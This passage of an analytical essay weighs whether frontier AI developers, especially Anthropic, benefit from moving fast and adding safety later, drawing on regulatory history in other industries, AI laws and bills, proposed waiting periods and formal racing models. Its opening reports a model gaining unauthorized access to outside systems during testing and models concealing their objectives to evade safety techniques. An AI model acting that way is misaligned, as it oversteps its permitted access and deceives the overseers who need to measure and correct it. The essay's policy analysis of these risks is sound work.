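Seventeen days after that report, Anthropic disclosed in its newly published prospectus that a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security testing. The company also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. Investors bought the shares in record amounts.

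The prospectus shows another weakness. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It counts in the company's favor that it found these customers, told investors about them, and gives up revenue by cutting them off. But it collected the money first, and even the low estimate is more than a third of what it earned in 2025.

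Anthropic also operated in a gray zone on copyright, downloading millions of pirated books to build a library for training its models. In 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. It made a first payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A rival that had licensed every book before training would have had to negotiate with thousands of publishers and authors while Claude was already on sale.

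Anthropic has also loosened its main safety promise. In 2023, when investors valued it at about $4 billion, it published a policy under which it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, reports that Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions in October 2024. Within a week, SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. TechTrenches dates the removal of the binding commitment to the time of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, in early 2026. It does not claim that the money caused the change, and the dates alone cannot show that it did.

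The original policy let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Mowshowitz similarly takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic was willing to place outside evaluators inside the company on its own, but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

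## Which conditions decide the outcome, and do they hold for AI?

Launching first and becoming legal later worked for Binance and Uber but went badly for Prosper and Done Global. Six conditions help explain the difference. The table describes each industry using the companies with the fullest records.

| Industry | Enforcement lag | Penalty against profit | Do buyers demand proof? | Network effect | Harm | Rules afterward |
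|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Over six years (Binance) | $4.3 billion, 2.7 times its profit from American users | Traders rarely, banks often | Strong | Stolen money, sanctions breaches | Looser in the US, tighter in Europe |
| Fintech | Almost three years (Prosper) | About $11 million, more than it had earned in fees | Lenders and depositors to some extent | Moderate | Lost or frozen savings | Tighter for lending sites |
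| Ride-hailing | First orders in about two months, but they stopped nobody (San Francisco) | $20,000 fines, later voided | No | Strong within a city | Crashes, some fatal | Looser in most US states, tighter in much of Europe |
| Telehealth | Nine months (Hims) to four years (Done) | From $3.65 million (Cerebral) to prison (Done) | Patients rarely, pharmacies yes | Weak | Drug misuse, psychosis | Looser in 2020, partly tighter in 2025 |

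A regulator's order did lasting damage when it stopped sales while a rival was open to take the customers, as LendingClub was in late 2008 and Waymo was in late 2023. No single factor separates the winners from the losers. Prosper operated for almost three years before the SEC's order and still lost its lead, while Sidecar and Lyft received their orders within months of launching and kept operating. Fines mattered less; Binance paid the largest one and stayed ahead.

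Most demands for proof came from organizations that had something to lose themselves, such as banks and pharmacy chains. Network effects helped Binance recover from a theft and brought Austin's riders back to Uber. Whether rules would tighten or loosen was the hardest condition to predict, as the SEC's retreat from both of its crypto cases showed.

With six conditions and four industries, other factors such as money and aggressive management could also explain the outcomes. The table is most useful as a checklist for a new industry.

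### Rules without a license

American and European developers can release a general-purpose AI model without a license, so the license-first course has no direct equivalent there. China is the main exception. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots with the government. American developers also have less freedom than the statutes suggest, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a proposal to require approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

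Elsewhere, the law mostly requires developers to describe their precautions and follow them. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale when the duties began.

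A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the code, each developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, so two companies could follow the same procedure and release models that differ greatly in safety.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Both states can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but neither law sets the level of safety the framework must reach. As with the Boeing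 737 MAX, a developer could comply with the rules and still sell something dangerous.

At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord keeps the United States on self-regulation. The companies later agreed that each must hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

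Congress has passed none of its three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
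| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | The regulator could impose them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, though the government could order emergency halts almost at once. Violators would face civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the Act's only Republican backer, said that companies should show they had "done their homework" before wide release.

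### The six conditions in AI

Enforcement lags for AI range from months to years. Italy blocked ChatGPT about four months after it launched, while Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books about four years after it began downloading them. The US government can act much faster when national security is involved, and so far it has done so mostly against Anthropic, the company with the most cautious reputation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only after an 18-month delay, and the lead among American developers could change several times before then.

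The maximum fines are tiny compared with Anthropic's sales. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum for a repeat violation, $3 million, would be about 23 minutes of sales. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a 2026 decision against Anthropic, the cap would have been 3% of $4.6 billion, or about $138 million, which the company was earning in 18 hours. The cap therefore lags behind the sales of a company that grows sevenfold in a year, though Anthropic's would pass $1 billion in 2027. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the N26 case suggests that this is the more serious threat.

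Buyers do ask for proof, but usually about their own data, and few seem to have left a developer because its product harmed somebody else. Job applicants may be more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

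Ordinary network effects look weak in AI, since a chatbot does not become more useful to someone because a friend has the same one, and large companies commonly use several models at once. But AI developers have a source of lasting advantage that none of the four industries had, because they can use their best model to help build the next one. Binance's early customers brought it more customers, but they did not help it write better exchange software. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

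The possible harm from AI is also much larger. A failed lender can repay its customers, but no developer could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escaped human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. After a disaster on that scale, a government might close the whole industry, including the careful firms. LendingClub and Waymo could profit from a rival's closure because regulators judged each company separately. AI regulators have no comparable record for telling a careful developer from a careless one within days.

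AI rules have moved in both directions. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature first passed fines of up to $30 million, then accepted a maximum of $3 million. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its duties on general-purpose models. Since the summer of 2026 the pressure in Washington has been toward stricter rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first FRONTIER Act, from July, as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force. Democrats lead all three proposals and take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could still veto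 a bill.

### What a waiting period does to a head start

Amodei wants the law to make developers wait before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to keep AI development from speeding itself up faster than people can check it. Developers could still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

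For example, a leading developer might finish a model 60 days before its rival finishes an equally good one. If the new model makes research go a quarter faster than the old one did, and there is no waiting period, the leader would do 75 days' worth of research at the old pace in those 60 days. Its lead would grow by 15 days.

If only the leader waits 60 days, both companies start using their new models on the same day, and the leader's extra 15 days disappear. If the law makes both wait, the leader starts on day 60 and the rival on day 120. The leader still gains 15 days, but two months later. A common wait therefore keeps the companies in the same order and slows how quickly the lead compounds. A company that tests its model for safety during the wait also loses no research time, because it could not have used the model for that research anyway.

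How much a single company loses by waiting depends on how far ahead it is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A voluntary wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of such a lead. Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days, which in the example would lose it 3.5 days of research. It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times attributes the difference between the two waiting periods to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but they had dipped below their offer price the week before, and one morning of trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the decision.

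*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, a head start of a few weeks with a new model gives less of an advantage than it sounds.

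Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company should delay if it believes it may be on course to cause a catastrophe, whether or not its competitors do. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can influence other developers more as one of the leaders. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

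### Three kinds of early safety work

Developers use "safety" for work with very different commercial returns, and the evidence from other industries applies to each kind differently.

Some safety compliance gives buyers assurance they ask for. A hospital wants to know that a model will not leak patient records, and a bank wants to know that its answers are reliable. The developer that can prove this wins the contract, so it has reason to pay for the proof. Circle's licenses and Teladoc's network of properly licensed doctors brought in business in much the same way.

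A second kind prepares for rules that a company expects. The company might keep records of a model's training, or set up a way to report incidents, before any law requires it. The benefit depends on the law arriving in roughly the expected form. A company that spent heavily in 2024 to meet SB 1047 would have prepared for duties that California never imposed. Companies also have reasons to wait. The first applicant often pays to work out what the regulator wants, as Stern found with medical devices, and an early precaution may become the permanent standard, as the ride-hailing firms feared.

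The remaining work reduces severe risks to people who are not customers, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or whether it hides what it is doing from its developers. When this work succeeds, the harm doesn't occur, and nearly all the benefit goes to the public. Buyers have little reason to pay for it, since a rival's customers benefit as much as the company's own.

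The three kinds of work are not always distinct. A company that learns to detect attempted misuse may sell that skill to banks, and a law can turn the third kind into the second. Even so, whether caution pays depends on the kind of work. The invented figures below show how a developer worth $50 billion might judge each one.

| Kind of work | Cost | Expected gain to the company | Would it pay alone? |
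|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance that buyers ask for | $50 million | $200 million in profit on new contracts | Yes |
| Preparation for expected rules | $50 million | $150 million in avoided retrofit costs, if the rule comes | Only if the chance is above one in three |
| Reducing a severe risk | $100 million | $50 million | No |

The last row assumes that the work cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which gives the world an expected benefit of $1 billion. As in the earlier break-even calculation, limited liability means the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected saving is only $50 million. It would therefore skip the work, which costs $100 million, even though the benefits are ten times the cost. A company worth over $100 billion would do this work voluntarily, but it would still turn down any project that cost more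 than its own expected saving.

### What racing models predict

The table leaves out rivals. Economists and philosophers have modeled companies or countries racing to develop a powerful technology. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range of width *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

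If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting its level by a tiny amount *d*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning an equally safe race instead of losing it is worth *es*. But the team would win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by *d*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the teams settle on *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or on full safety if that exceeds 1.

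| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), skill and safety equally important (*μ* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5), *μ* = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Full enmity, skill four times as important (*μ* = 4) | 0% | 20% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, and the risk falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher *μ*). The risk can also rise when teams know more. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, letting each team learn its own capability raises the risk from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity (*e*). A small lead therefore leaves little room for caution, which is worrying for developers a few months apart.

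Armstrong and colleagues modeled information about capabilities, so their finding about knowledge is not a good argument against audits or embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work inside a company). Auditors might reduce the pressure to cut corners by showing that a rival was also spending on safety, but the model doesn't include this effect. It also assumes a single prize with one winner, whereas several AI companies earn billions at the same time.

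In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager dropped the assumption that speed and safety trade off at a fixed rate. In their model, each developer divides its spending between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. They used a computer to calculate how much each developer would spend on performance and on safety when it expects its rivals to respond.

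They found that making computing power more expensive reduces the risk of disaster only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. Funding a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but funding one that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse. This is probably because a small advantage keeps the race close, which leads everyone to spend more on performance. Whether the result supports Anthropic's argument that a careful company should be among the leaders therefore depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks the standards Anthropic sets are still far too low.

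Neither model includes customers who pay extra for a safe product or regulators who punish an unsafe one. Both therefore fit work on severe risks much better than work on assurance that buyers want.

### Common rules and the charge of capture

Developers may want binding rules because each would gain if all of them did safety work that none would do alone. Suppose there are five companies like the one in the table of safety work, and a disaster caused by any of them would end all five businesses. If every company spends $100 million, the chance of disaster falls by half a percentage point, which saves each company $250 million on average and leaves it $150 million ahead. But a company that skips the work while the other four do it comes out $200 million ahead, so each has a reason to cheat. A law with real penalties can remove that reason, but a voluntary accord does not.

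The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies made a similar case to the Senate in September, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes and asking for government standards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for market share encourages carelessness, but pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of evaluations and audits, while the many companies that build small custom models cannot. Earlier, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported Sacks's view that the companies could slow down on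 their own and that liability, not an approval system, should discipline AI. Strict new liability rules are due to start in Europe on December 9.

Sacks's point about fixed costs is consistent with the evidence on licensing and with the logic of raising rivals' costs. It fits Amodei's outline less well, because Parekh reports that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A hospital adapting a small model would be exempt. The burden would fall on a newcomer that had already raised enough to train a frontier model, and an audit would probably be a minor expense for such a firm. A delay, such as an approval queue, could hurt it more, since it would have fewer products to sell in the meantime.

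Amodei also rejects two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, so that states can go further, and that complying with it should not shield developers from liability. However, he wants liability to depend on fault, which appears milder than what the SAFE AI Act proposes. And if all developers waited, they would keep their current competitive positions while his own company is near the front.
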